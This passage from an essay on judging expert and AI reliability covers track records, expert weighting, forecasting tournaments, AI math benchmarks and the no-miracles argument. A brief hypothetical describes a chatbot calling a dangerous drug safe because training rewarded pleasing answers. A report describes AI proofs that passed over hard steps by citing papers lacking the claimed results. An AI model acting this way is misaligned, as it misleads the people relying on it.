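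This matters most when people notice an expert because of her record. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. If each question has 1,000 possible answers and they guess at random, the chance that any of them gets even the first two right is about 0.1%.

A good outcome doesn't show expertise if it would have happened anyway, even when there were many possible answers to choose from. Most colds clear up within two weeks, so a healer whose patients have all recovered by then may know nothing about treating colds. Goldman therefore suggests that the novice check whether treated patients recover faster than untreated ones.

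Novices can seldom get such records, as Goldman admits. A juror can't leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right. The argument also doesn't cover claims that never become checkable. A novice can trust a forecast of an eclipse in 2130 because astronomers calculate it the same way as the eclipses that people have already seen. But if the same astronomer says that there are infinitely many universes, nobody will ever be able to observe whether she is right, and her method for predicting eclipses has no bearing on the claim.

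### Weighting experts by test questions

Governments often need estimates of things that nobody can measure in time, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *Classical Model* for such cases. It tests experts on some questions and applies the results to their answers on others. The *target questions* are the ones the client cares about. The *calibration questions* come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the organisers will be able to mark their responses.

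For each question, an expert must give three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Cooke then gives her two scores. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the true values fit those percentages, and *informativeness* is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

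Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, bases the accuracy score on this quantity:

G = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of calibration questions, and the sum runs over the four intervals that the expert's three numbers create. For each interval, p is the share of true values that should fall in it (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and s is the share that did. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large by chance.

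Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's ranges contain the true value eight times and the second's four times. For both experts, the hits and the misses are each split evenly between high and low. G is 0.9 for the first expert and 15 for the second, so their scores are about 0.83 and 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 400 times the weight of the second.

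Weights this uneven can depend on very few answers. In one panel on how substances disperse in the atmosphere, one expert had 77% of the weight. Dropping just one of the 23 questions could lower that to 41% or raise it to 100%.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights carry over to new questions. They used 33 studies done for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions, predicted the answers to the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about 0.1%.

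Performance weighting won on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, and on average its advantage came entirely from informativeness. The performance-weighted forecasts gave narrower ranges, which made them about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy, or calibration, was only about 75% as high. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall might prefer the wider ranges. However, Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis in which the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

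The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised doubts about the method in 2008. He dropped one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance 21% of the time.

Cooke replies that this test is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If Clemen drops one of the tails, the first expert seems four times as good as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. That forecast is then tested on the dropped tail. Dropping a question tends to favour the experts who got it wrong.

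Cooke is defending his own method, but the bias is real. Other researchers who dropped one question at a time found a significant advantage for performance weighting in one set of studies and none in a larger set. The most extensive analysis Cooke describes used every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of those studies.

A more basic limitation of all these tests is that they use some calibration questions in place of the target questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely observe the answers to the target questions, which is why the client needed experts. The results are good evidence that skill on some calibration questions carries over to others. Whether it also carries over to a target question, such as sea levels in 2100, depends on how closely the organisers matched the calibration questions to the targets.

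### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Some target questions have dates attached, so people can eventually check the answers. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with proven forecasting records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made such people famous during a five-year tournament on current events, in which his team picked a small group of top performers from more than 3,000 volunteers.

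The questions ranged from the next few years to 2100, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. They were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

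Participants did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) had reported a similar result for political experts. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so a forecaster could score well by expecting nothing dramatic, which is not much evidence of expertise.

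The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. They compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range. Researchers could only compare short-run accuracy with the size of people's long-run estimates, not with the accuracy of those estimates, because nobody yet knows what will happen by 2100. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5%. Two forecasters who are accurate in the short run say 4% and 6%, and two who are inaccurate say 1% and 9%. Both pairs average 5%, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate, but each accurate forecaster is much closer to the right estimate than either inaccurate one.

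The tournament also gave only a rough measure of skill. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations. With 38 questions, several of them about AI benchmarks, luck could easily hide real differences between individuals. The results do show that someone choosing between a forecaster who puts a risk at 1% and another who puts it at 20% cannot yet use their short-run records to decide.

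She might try counting only the questions closest to her own. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. If she wants to know about risks from AI, this favours the experts, though predicting how well AI will do on a maths test may not require the same skill as predicting whether it will cause a disaster.

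More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but the extinction questions will be of little use for judging forecasters even in 2100. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it has survived, a forecaster who put the chance of extinction at 1% will have given survival 99%, while one who put it at 10% will have given survival 90%. Survival would therefore shift the odds toward the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

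Some evidence about longer periods comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and three colleagues published the results in 2023. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage, which is some support for using short-run records to judge longer-run forecasts. But the evidence covers only two subjects, and change is rare in both.

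### AI answers that came before the truth

People who test AI have an extra reason to use questions whose answers are not yet public, because published answers may have been in a model's training data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became known through a contest based on measurements that laboratories had not yet released. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, uses only questions about events that have not yet happened when the models answer.

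Similarly, in *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research mathematics questions from their own work that they had already solved. Their proofs had never appeared online or in talks. They posted the proofs but kept them encrypted until 13 February, and anyone could try the questions in the meantime.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company first believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct. Marking was harder than the organisers expected, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the submitted AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet. A published answer doesn't settle whether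 a different proof is valid, so experts still had to read each one.

The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 mathematicians graded 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written which. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. The referees often found that solutions gave the routine parts of an argument in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. A student who checked only the steps she could follow would have found them carefully done and might have trusted the rest.

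The third round, in October 2026, penalised wrong answers. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so a system that expected to score either −1 or 1 should have answered only if it thought it was more likely to be right than wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. It solved 30% of the problems, but 60% of its answers were correct. Someone deciding whether to rely on one of its answers needs the second figure, though five answers are too few to estimate it well.

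Mathematicians had already found short proofs for all of these problems. In the second round, the organisers also used only problems that several AI models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. The scores therefore apply to a narrow class of problems, and a system may perform very differently on problems that nobody has solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AIs on 68 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They used a fixed list because, they note, AI companies usually announce successes and not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a system tried. Each system had to prove or disprove every problem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Nobody knew the answers when the test began, but anyone could verify a solution once it existed. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the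 others solved none.

The same model solved 70% of the First Proof problems and 3% of the Erdős problems. The sets differed in several ways. People had already tried and failed to solve the Erdős problems, Bloom had chosen them partly for their difficulty, and a Lean proof takes more work than an ordinary one. But someone who predicted this model's performance on open problems from the First Proof result alone would have been badly wrong.

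### Claims that settle early

A record of settled claims leaves out those that take longest to settle, which may differ from the rest. Another difficulty is that some claims can be proved right long before they can be proved wrong.

Suppose an enthusiast predicts that each of 100 inventions will arrive within ten years. Half of them do, at a steady rate. After two years, ten have arrived, and none of the other predictions can have failed yet, so the enthusiast has been right ten times out of ten. A sceptic who predicted that none of the 100 would arrive has been wrong ten times out of ten. After ten years, both will have been right half the time. A fair comparison would wait for the deadline or use only predictions due within two years.

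Similarly, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error in one had undermined two others that depended on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

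Three withdrawals among 722 papers is a rate of 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the share that were wrong. One of the papers was 199 pages long, and mathematicians could have read only a small part of the collection in four days. The number of errors they found depended on how much they read as well as on how many errors there were.

Leech and colleagues also report that 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean. These proofs provide little evidence about the other 58%, because the certified results would all be correct however many mistakes the model had made elsewhere. Readers would learn more from how often OpenAI found a mistake when it tried to turn an ordinary proof into a Lean one. If it tried this with 200 proofs and found mistakes in 10, readers could estimate that about 5% of similar unchecked proofs were wrong.

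OpenAI also disclosed in the release that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom had found that most such announcements omitted this total. OpenAI reported results on roughly 9% of the problems, which shows how often the model produces something worth publishing, but not how often its published proofs are right.

Short-range forecasts are settled first, and a hearer can partly correct for this by sorting a source's past forecasts by how far in advance they were made. Suppose a forecaster was right about 90% of yes-or-no questions one year ahead, 80% three years ahead and 70% five years ahead. Her overall record might be 80%, but that would be a poor guide to her forecasts twenty years ahead. If her accuracy kept falling by five points a year, it would reach 50%, the same as tossing a coin, for forecasts nine years ahead. It might also level off, and Tetlock's results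 suggest that the rate of decline depends on the subject.

This is harder to do for AI, because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI's entry solved five First Proof problems in June 2026, and its successor solved seven different problems of a similar kind in October. By the time anyone can score a model's ten-year forecasts, people will have stopped using it, and its record may be weak evidence about the models they use instead. Researchers could train a new model only on text written before 1990 and score its forecasts for 2015. This would test 25-year forecasts without the wait, though the model would have far less text to learn from than current ones do.

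## Does predictive success justify belief in what cannot be observed?

Scientists make many claims about things nobody will ever see, such as electrons and quarks. These claims will never become checkable, so people judge the theories behind them by their predictions about things they can see. Some of these predictions are extremely accurate. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles. It predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion.

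*Scientific realists* think that predictive success justifies belief in things nobody can see, such as electrons. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false. According to this *no-miracles argument*, a theory that makes many correct predictions is probably at least roughly true, including what it implies about things nobody can see, because it would be very unlikely to predict so well otherwise.

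Realists usually give the most weight to predictions of new facts, because scientists can adjust a theory to fit facts they already know. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier had relied on Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's later replaced, so realists claim only that successful theories are roughly true.

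Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, divides the argument into two steps. The first goes from a theory's success so far to the conclusion that it is right about everything observable, and the second from that conclusion to the theory's truth. The first step resembles trusting a forecaster's next forecast because the earlier ones came true. The second is harder to defend, because two theories could agree about everything observable but disagree about the rest, and no observation could then decide between them.

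### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of the second step, argued in 1980 that scientists can accept a theory without believing all of it. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons uses it to design experiments and believes what it implies about observable things, but may remain undecided whether electrons exist. Remaining undecided makes little practical difference, since an engineer who doubts that electrons exist will build the same circuit as one who believes in them.

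Van Fraassen offered another explanation of why current theories succeed. Scientists throw out theories that fail, so the ones that remain have good records. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin replied with a comparison to tennis. The qualifying rounds explain why everyone in a Wimbledon final is a great player, but they don't explain what makes a particular finalist great.

Selection also does not explain why theories keep succeeding. Someone who has been right ten times by tossing a coin still has only an even chance on the next question, but quantum electrodynamics has continued to pass new tests.

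Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, gives an empiricist explanation that does cover new predictions. Scientists look for simple and symmetrical hypotheses that extend what they have already observed, and this method happens to work in our world. A false theory produced by this method would then be as likely to succeed as a true one, so success would not be evidence of truth.

That is a strong assumption, because careful scientists also produce many theories that fail. But a weaker version would still damage the realist's case. If true theories always succeeded and false ones produced by good methods succeeded half the time, a success would only double the odds that a theory was true.

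### Successful theories that were false

In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were once successful but that scientists now consider badly wrong. One was the theory that heat is an invisible fluid, called caloric, and others involved the ether. Some false theories even predicted new facts. In the 1810s, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in the ether. Siméon Poisson, who doubted the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

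Laudan thought he could find half a dozen such failures for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things. If so, only one in seven successful past theories described real things, and we might expect the same of today's. This argument is called the *pessimistic induction*, and the idea behind it is older than Laudan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy was among the public figures who argued in the 1890s that scientific theories don't last, so science can at best make predictions.

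In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a different reason for pessimism. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted one theory without thinking of another that fitted their evidence just as well and was later adopted. When physicists accepted Newton's theory of gravity in 1800, for example, nobody had thought of Einstein's. If today's scientists are missing three alternatives to a theory, each as likely to be true as the theory itself, then its chance of being true is at most 25%.

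Nobody can count the alternatives that nobody has thought of. A long, unsuccessful search for them is some evidence that few exist, but Dieks points out that the search may have failed only because the problem is hard or because human scientists have limited abilities.

At other times, scientists knew of the better theory but had evidence against it. Astronomers once rejected the idea that the Earth moves, partly because they saw no yearly shift in the stars' positions. The shift was real but too small for them to detect. *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* argues that we probably need both misleading evidence and unconceived alternatives to explain past mistakes.

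### Believing only the parts that did the work

Park's *The Grand Pessimistic Induction* lists four realist replies to Laudan: present theories are more successful than past ones, Laudan's examples are a biased sample, those examples come from different fields, and scientists kept some parts of the old theories.

The last reply has led many realists to believe only the parts of a theory that its successful predictions required. To derive Poisson's bright spot, you need to assume that light spreads and overlaps like a wave, which physicists still believe, but you don't need the ether, which they have abandoned. On this view, the success of Fresnel's theory was good evidence that light behaves this way but no evidence for the ether.

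Those parts are hard to identify in advance. Most nineteenth-century physicists couldn't imagine a wave without something to carry it, so they would have said that Fresnel's prediction required the ether. Someone applying the rule to a current theory could make the same mistake.

Another problem, which Boge (2018) raises in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, is that nuclear physicists make successful predictions with models that contradict each other. Some models assume that the particles inside the atomic nucleus interact strongly, and others assume that they hardly interact. Each kind needs its own assumption to make its predictions, so anyone who believed every assumption behind a successful prediction would believe a contradiction. A realist could reply that each assumption is roughly right about some aspect of the nucleus, but the successful predictions alone don't show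 which aspect.

### How many candidate theories are true?

The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument contains a statistical mistake. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. People who expect a figure near 95% commit the *base-rate fallacy*, because they ignore how rare the disease is.

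Success is like a positive test for truth. Suppose true theories always succeed, false ones succeed with probability k, and a share t of all candidate theories are true. Then:

chance that a successful theory is true = t / (t + k × (1 − t))

If every true theory predicts successfully, 5% of false ones do too, and only 1% of candidates are true, then out of 1,000 theories, the 10 true ones will succeed along with about 50 false ones. A successful theory then has only about a 17% chance of being true. If 30% of candidates are true, that chance is about 90%.

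| Share of candidates that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true, if false ones succeed 5% of the time | The same, if false ones succeed 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 30% | 90% | 63% |

The last column uses a rate that Sprenger considers plausible for theories that are wrong even about some observable things. He mentions Newtonian mechanics and rational choice theory as false but useful.

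Magnus and Callender point out that the pessimistic induction contains the same mistake. If 1% of candidate theories are true and 5% of false ones succeed, there are about five successful false theories for every true one, close to Laudan's half a dozen. Laudan's ratio could therefore be right even if success were a good test of truth, as long as true theories were rare in the past. If 30% of today's candidates are true and 5% of false ones still succeed, about 90% of today's successful theories are true. But a realist who says this needs some reason to think the share of true candidates has risen from 1% to 30%.

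Magnus and Callender think that realists don't need the no-miracles argument if they have independent evidence about what share of theories are true, and that without such evidence they have to assume what they want to prove. The first claim seems too strong, because someone with good evidence that 5% of candidate theories are true would still learn a lot from a success that raised one theory's chance of being true to 51%. Finding evidence for even the 5% figure is the harder problem.

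People can test a microscope on objects they can also see unaided and then trust it on smaller ones, much as Philip Kitcher argues about Galileo's telescope. According to Dieks, the philosopher Mario Alai estimates that scientists can confirm at least 2% of theoretical hypotheses with instruments tested this way, and proposes 2% as the starting probability that a hypothesis is true. If false hypotheses predict successfully 5% of the time, a successful prediction would then raise that probability to 29%. But Dieks doubts that the 2% applies to hypotheses that instruments can't confirm, which may well differ from the ones they can.

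Other realists object to comparing theories with randomly chosen patients. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realism concerns only well-established theories, not all current ones. This restriction helps if well-established theories have passed several different tests. If a false theory had an independent 5% chance of passing each test, a theory that started with a 1% chance of being true would have an 80% chance after passing two. But a false theory that passes one test is probably more likely than other false theories to pass the next, as with Newton's theory, which passed thousands of tests.

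Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, also rejects the assumption of random sampling, and argues that the success of science as a whole supports the argument for individual theories. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, interprets her as taking this success as evidence that scientists tend to select true theories. He reports the objection that such a tendency doesn't determine the base rate. For example, good methods might make true theories ten times more common among the candidates, but this would help little if their share rose from one in a million to one in 100,000.

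### Using a field's success rate

The philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way to estimate the base rate in 2018. Instead of starting with one successful theory, they count how many of the theories tested in a field have succeeded. If true theories always succeed, then:

share of theories that are true = (share that succeed − k) / (1 − k)

Suppose 30% of a field's tested theories succeed, where true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time. Then about 26% of the theories must be true. A success would raise a new theory's chance of being true from 26% to 88%. Even if only 10% of the field's theories succeeded, a successful one would still have a 53% chance of being true.

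This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from earlier, with predictive success in place of a checker's approval. An auditor can measure a checker's mistakes on known cases, but nobody has a set of theories about unobservable things that realists and their critics agree are false. The 5% success rate for false theories is therefore an assumption, and the result depends on it. If the rate were 30%, the same field might contain no true theories.

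Dawid and Hartmann say that a realist still has to justify this assumption. They show that the no-miracles argument can avoid the base-rate fallacy, but they don't show that its premises are true. Howson (2013) had already examined an earlier defence of the argument in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* and concluded that there was no realistic hope of reviving it.

Boge doubts that one theory's success is much evidence of another's. Nyström recounts Boge's example of weather forecasters in ancient Greece, some of whom have done fairly well. Should we expect a new forecaster to do equally well just because she also talks about the weather? Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about her, we should treat her as a random pick from the group, and that a critic who disagrees must explain how she differs. He is treating the forecasters as exchangeable, which is reasonable for someone who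 knows nothing else, but scientists usually know a lot about how a new theory differs from earlier ones.

Boge's other objection concerns fields with many incompatible theories. Suppose a field has ten theories, no two of which can both be roughly true, and six of them succeed. At most one of the six is roughly true, so at least about 56% of the field's false theories succeed. Nyström replies that this would be a reason to give up the low success rate assumed for false theories, not to stop using success rates. That is a fair defence of the method, but the no-miracles argument would still fail in that field.

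### Can a random sample supply the base rate?

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has tried to replace Laudan's hand-picked examples with random ones. In 2013, he searched three scientific dictionaries and a history of science for the word "theory", found 124 instances and drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of these theories, and the figure rose to 27% when he included those still under debate.

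For a follow-up in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi drew 40 entries from 1,046 about theories and the things they describe. Scientists accepted 32 of them, including atoms, enzymes and quarks. They had abandoned three, including the ether, and were still debating five.

These samples are good evidence against the claim that scientists have abandoned most of the ideas in modern reference books. But *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post about the first study, notes that three of that study's four sources describe current science, so they probably leave out many discarded theories. It adds that scientists have had less time to find evidence against recent theories.

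Even a perfect list of past theories wouldn't supply the base rate. Mizrahi counted how many theories scientists now accept, but the dispute is about how many accepted theories are true. Judging the theories by current science assumes that current science is true. The calculation also needs the share of true theories among all candidates, including those that failed their first test and never appeared in a dictionary. Magnus and Callender think no one can count or fairly sample all these candidates. They add that we could draw conclusions about present theories from a random sample of past ones only if the share of true theories had stayed the same.

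Ludwig Fahrbach, another realist, replies that history is a biased sample. Sprenger reports Fahrbach's estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and that most of the theory changes pessimists rely on happened during the first 5% of all scientific work. Fahrbach argues that the major theories have been stable since 1950, despite far more testing. This is better evidence than stability over a century with little testing would be. But extra work tests a theory severely only if it produces new kinds of observation, and it may not help scientists think of an alternative.

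Magnus and Callender recommend dropping arguments about science as a whole and asking about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos. Base rates are often easier to find for these. When physicists looked for the W particle, which carries one of the forces inside atoms, they could use well-tested theories of other particles to estimate how often ordinary collisions would look like evidence of it.

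### Does AlphaFold contain an accurate picture of proteins?

In 2024, the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel applied the no-miracles argument to AI. Their main example was AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. In a contest that compared predictions with newly measured structures, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

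They argue that a system which accurately represents its subject will probably succeed, and one that doesn't probably won't. If success is common enough among systems of this kind, a successful one probably contains an accurate representation. They don't claim that this argument is sound, only that it is as good as the standard one. A critic who finds the AI version absurd could therefore reject the standard argument too.

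A map can be accurate without containing sentences, and brains seem to form representations without anyone intending them to. A network of numbers could likewise represent the world accurately, even if critics are right that it contains no theory that could be true. Predictions from ordinary theories also depend on more than the theory. To predict Neptune's position, Le Verrier used observations, approximations and a rule about the spacing of planets that turned out to be false. His success therefore supported the theory and these tools together more than any one of them.

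AlphaFold2 has two main stages. The first compares the protein with related ones and forms hypotheses about which parts lie close together, and the second turns these into a shape. It is hard to see how the second stage could be so accurate if the first stage's hypotheses were badly wrong. Training explains how AlphaFold2 came to work, but the three philosophers want to explain why the finished system works, and they say the explanation would be the same if the system had appeared from nowhere.

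Here too, predictive success is weak evidence of an accurate representation if systems often succeed without one. AI systems can often do so if the test resembles the training data. The tumour-detecting models that did well only at familiar hospitals probably hadn't learned what tumours look like in general. AlphaFold2's success on newly measured proteins is stronger evidence of an accurate representation.

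However, proteins with known structures are not a random sample, because some proteins are much easier to measure than others. The usual method has been to grow a crystal of the protein and scatter X-rays from it, but many proteins from cell membranes are difficult to crystallise, and some proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold2 learned mainly from a database of measured structures, and the contest could test it only on proteins whose structures had been measured. Its record is therefore weaker evidence about its accuracy on the rest. For a protein without a fixed shape, no single predicted structure could be right.

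In the abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, Rowbottom later announced two doubts about whether his argument is as plausible as the standard one and introduced a replacement based on *quasi-representation*. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defines quasi-representations as things that would be representations if they were about something. For example, a crack in a wall that happened to match the coast of Norway would not be a map of Norway, because nothing makes it about Norway, but a sailor could still navigate by it.

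The new argument concludes only that a successful AI contains something like the crack. This conclusion is easier to defend, and someone who rejects scientific realism can accept it. It may also be less interesting, since it could come close to saying that the system contains whatever makes it work. *Explaining AI's successes* responds to this charge of triviality, using the AI weather forecaster GraphCast as its example.

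A weather forecast can score well without giving an accurate picture of the weather. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) notes that AI forecasts do well on standard measures, such as root mean squared error, although people often question how realistic they are. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town will be right half the time and off by 10 millimetres in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 50. A forecaster who predicts 5 millimetres in each town will score better, with a squared error of 25 every time, even though that outcome will never happen.

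### Theories and speakers

Even if the AI version of the argument works, it supports a conclusion about what a system contains, not about everything the system says. This distinction matters for chatbots because their statements don't depend on one another the way a theory and its predictions do.

A theory's predictions follow from the theory and facts about the situation. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune followed from Newton's law of gravity, the observed orbits and his other assumptions. If the planet had not been where he predicted, at least one of these would have been wrong. Astronomers could therefore test a claim about gravity, which nobody can see, by looking through a telescope.

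Suppose a chatbot correctly gives the boiling point of alcohol and then explains why an ancient city fell. The boiling point doesn't follow from the explanation, so the chatbot would have been right about it even if the explanation was completely wrong.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and it entails a prediction that would have only a 5% chance of coming true if the claim were false. If the prediction comes true, the claim's probability rises to 69%. If a chatbot makes the same claim and is also right about something unrelated, the claim's probability stays at 10%, unless the correct answer gives us more reason to trust the chatbot.

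A chatbot's correct answers to questions we can check should often give us reason to believe its answers to questions we can't, because both may depend on the same abilities. But the correct answers can't show whether the chatbot is accurate in general or only on questions like the ones we checked. Goodman's emeralds raise the same problem, since the green emeralds examined so far are consistent both with all emeralds being green and with the unexamined ones being blue.

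Theories can also contain claims that their predictions don't test. Newton believed the centre of the solar system was at rest in absolute space, but his laws predict the same orbits if the whole solar system is moving at a constant speed. The success of his mechanics was therefore no evidence that the centre was at rest. Realists who believe only the parts of a theory that its predictions depend on would leave this claim out. Most of a chatbot's unchecked claims are like this one, because its checked answers didn't depend on them.

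A chatbot may also have learned accurate information but give an answer that contradicts it. For example, it might tell a hopeful patient that a drug is safe, despite having learned that it is dangerous, because its training rewarded pleasing answers. The no-miracles argument would at most support the accuracy of what the chatbot had learned, not of what it says. This problem doesn't arise for a theory, because anyone can work out what follows from it, and the result doesn't depend on who asks.

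People can sometimes test a chatbot's claim as they would a theory, by checking what it predicts. If a chatbot says that a leaking underground tank has polluted a well, the well's owner can infer that the soil should be more polluted closer to the tank and have samples tested. She would need to make sure that the claim implies this pattern and that other likely causes wouldn't produce it. Finding the pattern would then support the claim, regardless of the chatbot's track record.

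## Is it better to know how a source works or how often it has been right?

In 1610, Galileo announced that he had seen four moons around Jupiter through a telescope. Anyone could test the telescope on earth by looking at a distant building and then walking over to it, but nobody could check its view of Jupiter this way. Galileo had no adequate theory of the telescope's optics to offer in place of that check. He promised a book on how it worked but, according to Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?*, never published one.

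In 2001, Philip Kitcher used the case of Galileo's telescope to defend belief in things nobody can see. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus 2003) sets out the argument. Once the telescope had worked in Venice, nobody worried that it might fail in London, and Galileo had to make the difference between earth and sky seem just as irrelevant. His telescope showed people with ordinary eyesight details that only the sharp-eyed could see unaided, both on the ground and in the sky. He also recorded changes in the heavens, which many scholars had thought were unchanging and unlike anything on earth. Kitcher drew the general rule that if a method gives correct answers right up to the limit of what we can check, we should trust it beyond that limit unless we have a good reason to think the limit matters.

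Some of Galileo's contemporaries thought they had a reason to distrust the telescope when it was pointed at the sky. Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky* describes a demonstration in Bologna, after which the astronomer Antonio Magini and his assistant Horky maintained that Jupiter's moons were an optical illusion. Horky wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonders on earth but deceived people in the sky, where it showed single stars as double. The worry was sensible, because a flawed lens can turn one point of light into two, and the same flaw may be hard to notice when looking at a church tower. Tests on buildings could therefore miss the kind of error that would create a false moon.

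The observations themselves gave some reason to trust the telescope. A bad lens might produce stray spots, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) points out that it would hardly produce spots that seemed to undergo eclipses and move like a small planetary system. Others also saw the moons, including Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant who built his own telescope and found them within two months of Galileo's announcement. Kitcher credits Galileo with distributing telescopes, but Biagioli finds that Galileo sent them to princes and cardinals and kept them from rival astronomers. This secrecy made Santini's confirmation more valuable, because a telescope built without Galileo's help was less likely to have the same faults as Galileo's telescopes.

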